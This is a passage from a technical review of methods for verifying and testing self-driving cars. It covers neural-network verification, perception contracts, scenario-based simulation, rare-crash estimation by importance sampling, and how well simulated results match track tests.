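| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | The estimated distance to the car ahead is close to the requested one | 8 of 21 proved, 12 disproved, 1 undecided |
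| Image generator joined to an aircraft steering network | Steering stays close to a simple formula | 59 of 60 proved, 1 disproved |

Two of the three sign classifiers label more than 95 percent of ordinary German test signs correctly, but the verifier found small changes that fooled them in most cases. The object detector did much better, but its designers had trained it to resist such changes and given it images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

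Companies seldom publish the size of the networks in their production cars, so outsiders cannot make an exact comparison. Such networks typically process several camera streams at once, with a million or more pixels per frame, whereas VGG-16 takes a single image of 224 by 224 pixels. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) cites an evaluation in which even a small drone's vision network was larger than any the competition had covered by then. The competition has since added VGG-16, which is larger than its earlier networks. But the parameter count is only part of the difficulty. A proof also gets harder as the set of inputs grows, and the 18 proofs about VGG-16 cover very small sets.

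Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network listed by Ladner and colleagues, trained to resist changes of 8/255 of the brightness range, correctly labels 57 percent of the photographs, and the verifier could prove the label both correct and stable for only 35 percent.

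Verifiers also have bugs. In the main part of the contest, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the program in fourth place. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want every program to eventually output a proof that separate software can check, as KeYmaera X already does for RSS.

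VNN-COMP examines networks in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues report on a companion contest, part of ARCH-COMP 2026, in which the programs must analyze how a network and the machine it controls behave together over time.

### Why small pixel changes say little about fog or night

Most image tasks in VNN-COMP use a ball around an image, meaning the original plus every version in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The limit is usually between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 percent at most. A proof over such a ball is useful against faint sensor noise or an attacker who alters pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but it doesn't cover fog or darkness, which change pixels far more.

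Enlarging the ball does not help. Suppose the road surface has a brightness of 0.4 and the lane marking 0.7, and at night they fall to 0.1 and 0.3. A ball that includes the night image must let every pixel change by 0.4, so it also includes an image in which road and marking are both 0.5. The marking is then invisible, and no network could steer by it. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) argue in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that, for night driving in general, a ball of that size is full of images that no camera could take. A verifier would reject a good network because of these images.

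Changes of viewpoint are just as hard to verify. In one VNN-COMP task, a network classifies objects in a room while the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Steering between clear and degraded images

Ghalan and colleagues, at Western Michigan University, looked for a set of images that would include fog and night without the impossible ones. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because it can render one view twice from exactly the same camera position, first in clear weather and then in fog, at night or under a low sun. Between the two images they defined a family of blends:

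blend = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

For each camera position the verifier then has one unknown number, as in the toy example, instead of thousands of pixels.

The team had first tried a standard equation for fog. It imitated the look of CARLA's fog fairly well, but the steering network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's. Pairs of real photographs were unsuitable because the clear and bad-weather images came from separate drives and showed slightly different views. The team left out rain, which CARLA renders with some randomness.

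The team trained two networks for a highway loop and two for an urban arterial road. On each road, one network learned only from clear images and the other from a mixture of clear, fog, night and low sun. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Each learned to imitate a larger network that the team did not try to verify, because computing bounds takes more computation as networks grow. The simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, had one camera and travelled at a constant 20 mph while the network controlled only the steering. On the arterial road, a conventional controller drove the car through the two intersections, which the team excluded from the results.

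The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.16 metres wide with its mirrors, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. To turn this into a limit on steering, the team used the approximation

sideways drift = v² × T² × steering error / (2L)

where v is the car's speed, L the distance between its axles and T the time for which the error persists. With T at 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 2.19 feet.

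The verifier then bounded how far the blends could move the steering from its clear-weather value at each camera position. It split the range of s into 16 pieces and used the basic form of CROWN. Ghalan and colleagues averaged the changes over the lap, because an error that reverses within a few frames hardly moves the car, and compared the average with the limit. They let s vary from position to position. Testing even ten values of s at each of the 133 positions on the arterial road would mean driving 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation covers all of them in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

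They also drove each network for three laps in each condition, with the fog, darkness or low sun always at full strength.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed images | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear images only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
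| Arterial, mixed images | Stayed in lane, **not proved** | Stayed in lane, **not proved** | Stayed in lane, proved |

The proofs match the laps in ten of the twelve cases. All six highway cases match, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team chose T from the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on that same highway. The team then kept that value for the arterial road, where four of the six cases match.

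The two disagreements are steering errors that the team found using the bounds but not in the laps. The network trained on mixed images held its lane during laps of the arterial road in fog and at night. But for some sequences of strengths that varied from one camera position to the next, its average steering error reached 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network really produces these errors on those images, so they do not come from loose bounds. It is less clear whether they matter on a road, because the positions are about 14 metres apart and fog does not switch between thick and absent over that distance, although fog banks and street lamps do make visibility vary along a road.

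The other finding is that the arterial network trained only on clear images had larger average errors at intermediate strengths than at full strength. At full strength, its average error was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times under a low sun, so a calculation for those images alone would have passed it. The error reached 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 under a low sun. Ghalan and colleagues think this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions. That explanation seems incomplete, because the laps used full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. Averaging over a whole lap may have hidden a large error on one bend if an opposite error on another cancelled it. The team has not yet driven laps at the intermediate strengths but plans to do so.

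Several of these results depend on T, because the limit is inversely proportional to its square. If T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the fog result of 1.01 would fall within the limit. If it were 1.5 seconds, roughly how long a surprised driver takes to react, the limit would be about 50 percent larger and both varying sequences would pass. The highway results are less sensitive and hold over a 1.7-fold range of T. Speed matters just as much as T. At 40 mph, with the same T, the car could tolerate only a quarter of the steering error.

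A proof here also bounds only the change from clear-weather steering, which may itself be poor, so it doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. With the arterial network trained on mixed images, the car strayed up to 1.30 feet from the lane centre in clear weather. Under a low sun, a condition for which the network had a proof, it strayed 2.19 feet, the entire allowance. The blends also only approximate weather. As real fog thins, nearby objects become clear before distant ones, but a blend clears everything by the same fraction.

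Even so, the method can handle night and fog, which pixel balls cannot, and it identifies specific levels of darkness or fog that testers would otherwise have had no reason to try.

### Linking pixels to the car's position

A blend starts from already rendered camera positions. To cover every position in a range, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a second network in 2021 to imitate the camera of an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. This second network takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers representing variations in the surroundings, and produces an image. It and the steering network are joined into a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can check over whole ranges of positions. This combined network is the aircraft network in the VNN-COMP table, and nine programs solved all 60 of its tasks.

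The road image generator in the same table works similarly, drawing a car at a requested distance. In both cases the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator never draws a wet road with reflections, the proof does not apply to such roads, and the verifier gives no warning of this.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois uses a "perception contract", which lists the estimates that the perception software may give for each true state of the car. This avoids having to describe images, for example by defining a lane marking in pixels. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define the contract by two conditions in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Conformance means that the software's estimate is always on the list, in a stated range of environments. Correctness means that the car stays safe whichever listed estimate its controller receives. If a car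 is half a metre left of the lane centre, and its controller would steer it back for any estimate from 0.2 to 0.9 metres, those estimates could form the contract for that position.

Hsieh and colleagues, from the same group, built the first contracts for a small electric vehicle in simulation. LaneNet, an existing lane-detection network, estimated the vehicle's heading and its distance from the lane centre. The researchers divided the possible positions into cells and measured LaneNet's typical bias in each. They then calculated how far an estimate could stray from that biased value before the steering code broke a condition that keeps the vehicle in its lane. They used CBMC, a program that checks C code, to verify the controller and a model of the vehicle's motion.

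Hsieh and colleagues could only measure how often LaneNet's estimates met the contract. In some conditions more than 90 percent did, and in others far fewer. At ten images a second, a 90 percent rate would still leave an average of one estimate a second outside the proof. They also warn against reading the figure as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions evenly, while a car in real driving is in some positions more often than others. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) raises a related objection, that the method does not formally bound how often real errors fall outside the contract.

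Researchers have since applied contracts to other vehicles, including landing aircraft in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). Miao and colleagues invert the contracts while the car is driving. Their software uses each estimate to infer the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of these. They tested this in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system had broken a safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73 percent, and made the corrected trips 2.8 percent longer on average. In the other 12, the inferred set, which the researchers had learned from data, did not always contain the true state.

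A contract built from sunny images may also fail in new surroundings, such as snow. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no guarantee with two probabilities. The first is a lower limit on the chance that the system stays safe if its perception errors are as common as the model allows. The second is the probability that this model still fits the new surroundings, given data collected there. If snow makes the errors more frequent, the second probability falls, which means the guarantee is weaker. The researchers have tested the idea only on an artificial navigation task and a simple computer game about a car on a hill.

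### Which images contain a pedestrian?

All these methods work around the same problem, which is that the correctness of perception is, in the words of Hsieh and colleagues, "hard if not impossible to specify". The natural specification for a pedestrian detector is that it must report the pedestrian in every image that contains one, but no one can define those images mathematically. People vary in size, posture and clothing, and a car door or a bus shelter may hide all but a leg. Engineers train networks on labelled examples because they have no exact formula for recognizing a pedestrian, and the examples don't determine the correct output for other images.

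They respond by specifying the behaviour of the whole car. The requirement "stay between the lane markings" is clear even if "lane marking" has no clear definition, and they work back from it to a contract that states which errors the perception system is allowed to make. This also allows for harmless mistakes. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next may delay braking by only a tenth of a second.

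The reply is persuasive for lane keeping, where perception produces a number that can be slightly wrong. An engineer could write a similar, sound contract for pedestrians, such as "if someone is standing within 40 metres, report a person within a metre of the true position at least once every three frames". But proving that the detector meets it for every person in every light would again require describing a set of images that nobody can describe. Missed frames also tend to occur in a row, because whatever hides a person from the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next.

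*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a template for arguing, step by step, from the safety requirements of the whole car to performance requirements for its perception software. The reasoning can be formal, but the evidence that the software performs well enough comes from tests. The performance requirements specify which errors developers need to count and how many are acceptable.

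A simulator avoids the problem of definition, because whoever places a pedestrian in the scene also records her position. Ghalan and colleagues relied on this control when they rendered matching clear and foggy views. A proof about rendered images can therefore have an exact specification, but it covers only the people, clothes and weather that someone has modelled.

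## Simulated scenarios and the search for rare crashes

Simulation can test driving software that is too complex for a proof, but each run covers only one case. A computer supplies the ADS with recorded or artificial sensor data and calculates how the car moves and how other road users react. In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next, unlike in a replayed recording. The tester needs no access to the software's internal workings, and simulated crashes injure nobody. Engineers must check separately whether a real car would behave the same way.

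Most simulated miles would be as uneventful as real ones, so testers have to choose which situations to simulate. They can replay crashes that have already happened, search for new ones, or alter the traffic so that crashes become common and then correct for the change.

### From a description to a single run

PEGASUS, a German research project on highway automation, popularized writing scenarios at several levels of detail. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels, shown here for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

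| Level | What the tester writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
| Abstract | Formal conditions | She starts behind the van and enters the lane before the car passes |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | Car at 20 to 30 mph, pedestrian at 1 to 2 m/s, 10 to 40 metres apart |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 26 mph, 1.4 m/s, 18 metres |

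A simulator can run only the concrete version. Testing ten values for each of the three parameters takes 1,000 runs. Adding the light, the height of the van and the wetness of the road, with ten values each, raises the total to a million, a problem engineers call parameter explosion.

Traffic data can help narrow the ranges. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a test in which another driver cuts in ahead of the car. They described each cut-in by the difference in speed and the gap, and took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. For each combination, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake and compared this with human braking in cut-ins. They left out cases that needed harder braking than any driver had shown, and sampled most densely from cases where fewer than 1 percent of drivers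 had matched the required braking. The ADS had three attempts at each case, and a collision in any of them counted as a failure.

Scenario languages save testers from writing each run by hand. In Scenic, a tester writes a short program with probability distributions for positions, speeds and behaviour, and the computer samples concrete scenes from it. Bartocci and colleagues object that the tester must still spell out how the scenario unfolds. They prefer OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language in which the tester states only what must be true. In an overtake, for example, one car must start 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, then drive in the lane to the left, and finish 5 to 10 metres ahead of the other car in the original lane.

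Their program, RoadLogic, converts such a description into simulations within minutes. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that meets the conditions, and a motion planner turns the sequence into paths that cars could drive. After the simulation, a monitor checks whether the run matches the description. Without this check, a test could count as passed even though the overtake never took place.

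### Turning a safety rule into a score

Searching for crashes requires a way to tell which of two crash-free runs came closer to a crash. A common solution is to write the safety rule in signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to quantities such as speed and distance. Each run then gets a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the run meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores to judge robots whose software the examiner cannot inspect.

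For the rule "always stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian", the score is the car's closest distance to the pedestrian during the run, in metres, minus 1. A run with a closest distance of 1.4 metres scores 0.4, and one with a closest distance of 0.7 metres scores −0.3. For a rule with "eventually", such as "eventually stop", the best moment of the run determines the score instead of the worst. A search program can then change the scenario step by step to lower the score.

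Sakano and colleagues point out that the scores for different rules have no common scale, so driving 0.3 metres too close is not comparable with driving 0.3 m/s too fast. Even a single score can bias the search toward one kind of crash. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) scored runs by time to collision, roughly how long two vehicles would take to collide if they carried on as they were. They measured it from the middle of the car, which is closer to the sides than to the bumpers. Sideswipes therefore produced the lowest scores, and the search found many of them.

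### Replaying fatal crashes

Real crashes are a natural source of scenarios because nobody can dismiss them as far-fetched. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts from the 107 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its first driverless taxis. An engineering firm that did not know the purpose of the work reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records. Of these, 72 involved a suitable vehicle on a road that Waymo's cars could use.

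The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's ADS. They distinguished the initiator, whose unexpected action began the sequence, from the responder, who had to react.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another driver ran into the back of the simulated car.

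The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated car approached each scene in its own way, within the speed limit and obeying the signals, while many of the original drivers were impaired. The result shows that the ADS does not repeat those human mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only an ADS would make, since no human crash contains them. Scanlon and colleagues also ran each case only once, without varying the uncertain details of the reconstructions, and they warn against treating the results as a full estimate of safety.

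Drivers who were drunk or looking at a phone are also a low standard for the responder role. In a 2022 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the ADS with a model driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a standard nobody meets all the time. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, and the researchers fitted it to data from attentive human drivers. The model brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², either in a straight line or while swerving left or right. Only the best of the three outcomes counts, which favours the model because a real driver would have to choose one, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) note in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*.

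Sixteen of the responder cases required an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's ADS avoided 12 of those crashes and the model driver avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the ADS reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model by 84 percent, mainly because the ADS reacted earlier. The difference in crashes avoided comes from two cases at intersections, which is weak evidence for a general advantage.

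The comparison also covers only the last moments. The model driver takes over from Waymo's car at whatever speed and position that car has reached, so it benefits from any earlier caution. In one case, the starting speed put the model at a disadvantage. Waymo's car was travelling at the speed limit, slightly faster than the original driver, and the model's crash was a little worse than the real one.

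Waymo has since made the model driver the standard its software must meet. Before it starts driverless service in a new area, it tests the software on a large library of simulated emergencies caused by other road users. Kusano and colleagues explain that the library combines crash records, near misses, the company's own test drives and engineers' knowledge of the system. They group the scenarios by type, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model, so good results with cyclists cannot offset poor ones at junctions. Waymo also sets a stricter response time for the model when the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist than when it is a vehicle.

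To keep the library manageable, Waymo concentrates on scenarios where a faster reaction makes a difference. More cases that the model driver avoids easily, or cannot avoid at all, would add little to the comparison. The test also excludes secondary crashes, such as when the car swerves round a pedestrian into the next lane and another driver hits it there.

### Searching for new failures

Falsification is an automated search for test conditions under which a system breaks its specification. Unlike a replay, it can find crashes that have never happened. It can also find crashes that hardly matter, such as one in which a pedestrian sprints straight at the car from two metres away. Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most likely failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe an earlier study that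 used it for a car approaching a pedestrian. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. The tester chooses what the search may change at each moment, here the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings, and assigns a probability to every possible change.
2. The search program picks a sequence of changes, and the simulator runs the ADS against it.
3. The program scores the run. A collision earns a reward, a near miss earns more than a wide one, and every improbable change costs points.
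4. A learning algorithm adjusts the choices to raise the score, and the cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out.
5. The tester examines the best-scoring crash.

Suppose one crash needs three changes, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another needs a single sensor error with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The first has a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so the program selects it, and the engineers learn about the more pressing problem.

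The algorithm in step 4 is usually a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It needs no knowledge of how the ADS works, so it is suitable for large neural networks. Its main weakness, according to Corso and colleagues, is that it may keep finding one kind of failure and miss others. If it reports 500 crashes, they may all be variations on the same one. Finding no crashes does not show that the car is safe, because the search may have been poor.

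### Estimating how often crashes happen

O'Kelly and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability of a crash because they could do so without defining correct driving or assigning blame. They imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on whom the car endangers at the junction. Estimating a crash probability does, however, require a model of normal traffic.

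The simplest approach is to simulate normal traffic repeatedly and count the crashes. If each run has a small probability p of a crash, N runs estimate p with a relative standard error of about 1/√(pN). Since pN is the expected number of crashes, a 10 percent error requires about 100 crashes, however rare they are. At one crash in a million runs, the tester needs about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making crashes more common and then correcting for the change. Imagine a car that crashes only if one driver cuts in and another, just ahead, brakes hard. In normal traffic, each event happens in one run in 1,000, independently of the other, so both happen in one run in a million. The tester alters the traffic so that each event happens in one run in 10, and both then happen in one run in 100. Every crash now counts only as a fraction, called its weight:

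weight = probability of the run in normal traffic / probability of the run in altered traffic

The weight here is one in a million divided by one in 100, or 1/10,000. About 10,000 runs produce the required 100 crashes. Multiplying 100 by the weight and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct crash probability, one in a million, with a ten-thousandth of the work.

In realistic traffic the weights vary, which can make the estimate unreliable. If 99 of the crashes had a weight of 1/10,000 and the last had a weight of 1/100, that one crash would roughly double the result. The weights also shrink or grow quickly, because each is a product over every decision that the tester altered. With ten drivers making 100 decisions each, raising the probability of every chosen action by 1 percent produces a weight of about 1/21,000. The tester therefore needs to alter the traffic just enough to cause crashes.

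### What the first large experiments saved

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to search automatically for dangerous traffic behaviour. They modelled six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with one car under test and the other five trained to imitate drivers in videos of that road. The program simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous few percent, adjusts the traffic model to make similar runs more likely, and repeats. After the search, the traffic boxed in the car under test, and the vehicles behind it drove about 20 percent faster.

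A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that drove mainly by lidar.

| Threshold | Ordinary sampling, 1.3 million runs | Ordinary sampling, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
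| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling helped with the rare events but made little difference to the common ones. O'Kelly and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling.

That multiple leaves out the runs used in the search, which numbered 500,000 for the lidar-based car. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for ordinary sampling, the standard error in the first row would have been about 4.5, half the error from importance sampling. The search is therefore worthwhile only if testers reuse its result or keep it short. For a second car, which drove mainly by camera, the search took 20,000 runs, and the method still beat ordinary sampling with those runs included.

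The savings can be much larger when crashes are rarer and the program alters fewer decisions. Mcity, a research partnership led by the University of Michigan, describes a *Nature* study by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). The team used dense reinforcement learning, which removes uneventful stretches from the training data and keeps the moments when someone's next move could cause a crash. The simulated drivers learn when a dangerous manoeuvre is worth making and otherwise drive normally, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

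The team tested a real car on an urban and a highway track, surrounded by virtual traffic. The car braked and steered on real tarmac, but virtual vehicles that cut in could not injure anyone. The car's sensors cannot detect virtual vehicles, so the test setup must supply them to the software, and the test therefore gives little evidence about perception. The method makes crash-rate estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *TeraSim* (2025), which presents an open-source simulator from the same group. These figures are not directly comparable with O'Kelly and colleagues' 2 to 20 times, because the possible speed-up is greater for rarer events.

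TeraSim also uses real crash data to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes, so that the overall accident rate matches the real one. Liu and colleagues used it in 2025 to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in simulated city traffic. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times their comparison rate of 3 per million miles for human drivers. At that rate, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. The experiment does not show how well the method works for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver.

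### Estimates that miss a kind of crash

In the third row of O'Kelly and colleagues' results, the importance sampling estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from 1.3 million ordinary runs. This could be chance, but an estimate that is too low is also the typical sign of a search that has missed some crashes.

Suppose the car in the earlier example also crashes whenever a pedestrian runs out from behind a van, which happens in three runs per million, so the true crash probability is now four in a million. The tester has made the drivers more dangerous but has not changed the pedestrians' behavior. There is a 97 percent chance that 10,000 runs contain no such pedestrian. The tester then reports one in a million with a standard error of 10 percent, and the data give no sign of the error.

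Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that importance sampling can fail in this way, giving an estimate that is too low with an apparent error that looks acceptable. They propose training a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the failures, with some margin, and estimating the probability of that whole region. This gives an upper limit on the crash probability, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the shape of the dangerous region. Corso and colleagues instead combine several altered versions of the traffic, each of which can be trained to produce a different kind of failure. Including normal traffic in the mixture also prevents any weight from becoming very large, but it does not make an overlooked crash more common.

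The search can be very effective in small problems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a model of one car following another. A set of starting conditions was calculated to be safe on the assumption that the follower could brake at 8 m/s², but in the test it could brake at only 3 m/s². The resulting crashes all began in a thin strip at the edge of the set, which ordinary sampling would probably have missed. With importance sampling, 100 times as many runs reduced the error almost 100-fold, compared with about tenfold for ordinary sampling. However, there are far fewer ways to crash in this two-car model than on a city street.

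### Why finding failures does not measure risk

Developers can use examples of crashes to fix a car, but to judge whether it is safe enough, they need to know how often it would crash. The number of failures found in a search doesn't measure this. If a search finds 50 failures in one version of the software and 10 in the next, the new version could still be more dangerous, because its 10 failures might happen every day.

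*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) shows how much a measured collision rate depends on the scenarios tested. Its program learned from human crashes how to create risky situations, which raised the collision rate from 1.7 to 20 percent in one comparison. Because the increase came from the scenarios, neither figure is the risk of a crash on a real trip. Waymo's scenario library does not provide that risk either. Kusano and colleagues do not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, and they state that they do not aim to estimate a crash rate.

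An overall rate has the opposite weakness, because it can be low even if the car fails badly in one recognizable situation, such as children crossing outside a school. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore use both kinds of test in the 2026 version of the Michigan method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. One resembles a driving test, with fixed scenarios that a competent driver should handle, and the other estimates a crash rate in free-flowing simulated traffic. The researchers argue that fixed scenarios are not enough, partly because the danger is usually already present when the test begins, so the test does not show whether the car tends to create dangerous situations, for instance by lingering in another driver's blind spot.

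In the 2025 experiment, the 14 fixed scenarios represented 71.5 percent of crashes in the chosen setting. Autoware passed 6 of them according to the paper's abstract and 8 according to its main text. In the free-flowing traffic, the car then stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault the researchers had not anticipated. They reported it to the developers, who fixed it.

### Why the list is never known to be complete

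A falsification program can change only what the tester has allowed it to change. If simulated pedestrians can walk and run but not lie down, the program cannot test how the car responds to a person lying in the road. Importance sampling has the same limit. If the traffic model gives an event a probability of zero, its weight is also zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate however often the tester simulates it.

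When Waymo prepared to move from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues compared the scenarios from Chandler with what the company's test vehicles had recorded in the new areas. Pedestrians were 8 to 9 times as common in the new areas as in Chandler, and groups of more than 20 were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. The Chandler scenarios included few or no scooter riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk, or people who appear from behind a double-parked truck. Waymo added scenarios for both, along with one in which somebody jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path.

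Kusano and colleagues say that the library converges on a representative set as the company repeats this process. This is plausible for common situations, since each new one that a test vehicle records goes into the library, but less convincing for rare ones. A million miles of test driving has a 90 percent chance of missing a situation that arises once in 10 million miles.

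## How well simulated results match real driving

A simulated crash is informative about a real car only if the real car would have behaved the same way, and running more simulations does not show whether it would. For example, the error margin of an importance sampling estimate accounts for the limited number of runs, but not for simulated brakes that are stronger than the real ones.

In their October 2026 mapping study of the reality gap between simulated and real driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two errors that the gap can cause. False confidence occurs when a car passes a test in simulation that it would fail in reality, which can put a dangerous car on the road. A false alarm occurs when a car fails in simulation but would pass in reality, so engineers look for a fault in the car when the fault is in the simulator. A developer can trade one error for the other. If simulated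 cars must stay 2 metres from pedestrians instead of 1, fewer dangerous versions will pass, but more safe ones will fail.

### Where a simulated drive can differ

The mapping study divides a test into six components, any of which can differ from reality. The examples in the table are for a car that brakes for a pedestrian.

| Component | What it covers | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road, weather and light | The simulated road is flat and the real one slopes |
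| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | The simulated pedestrian never hesitates |
| Perception | What the sensors report | The simulated lidar returns fewer points from her coat |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position | The simulated satellite signal has no errors |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and the car's motion | The real brakes take longer to respond |
| Control | The driving software and the computer that runs it | The laboratory computer is faster than the car's |

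One test can mix real and simulated components. In the Michigan track tests, for example, the actuation was real and the actors were virtual.

Physical tests can also differ from the conditions they are meant to reproduce. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from a test ground where sprinklers set to 10, 25 and 50 mm of rain an hour delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm. They also took readings at 45 points in an artificial-rain area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that rain fell unevenly even at a single setting. A car that passes a test "at 50 mm an hour" may therefore have faced only about 31 mm, so the result could give false confidence.

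### One crossing, simulated and then driven

The most direct way to measure the reality gap is to run the same test in simulation and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The team came from the University of California, LG Electronics and a regional branch of the motoring association AAA.

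The researchers used a single scenario, in which a car turning right at a junction meets a pedestrian who hesitates partway across the road. Three numbers describe her behaviour: how long she waits before setting off, how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. The researchers built a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of the site from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, wrote the scenario in Scenic, and simulated 1,294 versions of it. Apollo 3.5, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu, drove the car. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2 percent of the simulations.

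The team then picked seven cases to repeat on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two had been safe with settings close only to those of other safe cases. A Lincoln MKZ ran the same software, and a dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the team managed only 23 runs.

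| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 | 14 |

62.5 percent of the track runs of unsafe cases were unsafe, and 93.3 percent of the runs of safe cases were safe. These percentages are very uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 percent and 68 to almost 100 percent. But the eight runs of unsafe cases covered only two cases, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

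Simulation helped the team choose what to test. With so few unsafe cases among the 1,294, a day of track runs picked at random might well have found none. Using simulation to clear a car is riskier, because safe results are so much more common that a 7 percent error rate among them can matter more than a 37 percent error rate among unsafe ones. If the track percentages applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 that were unsafe in simulation would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 that were safe in simulation. The simulator would have missed five-sixths of the dangerous cases. The true share is probably lower, because the team deliberately took three of its five safe cases from near the boundary, and the only unsafe run among the 15 came from one of those three.

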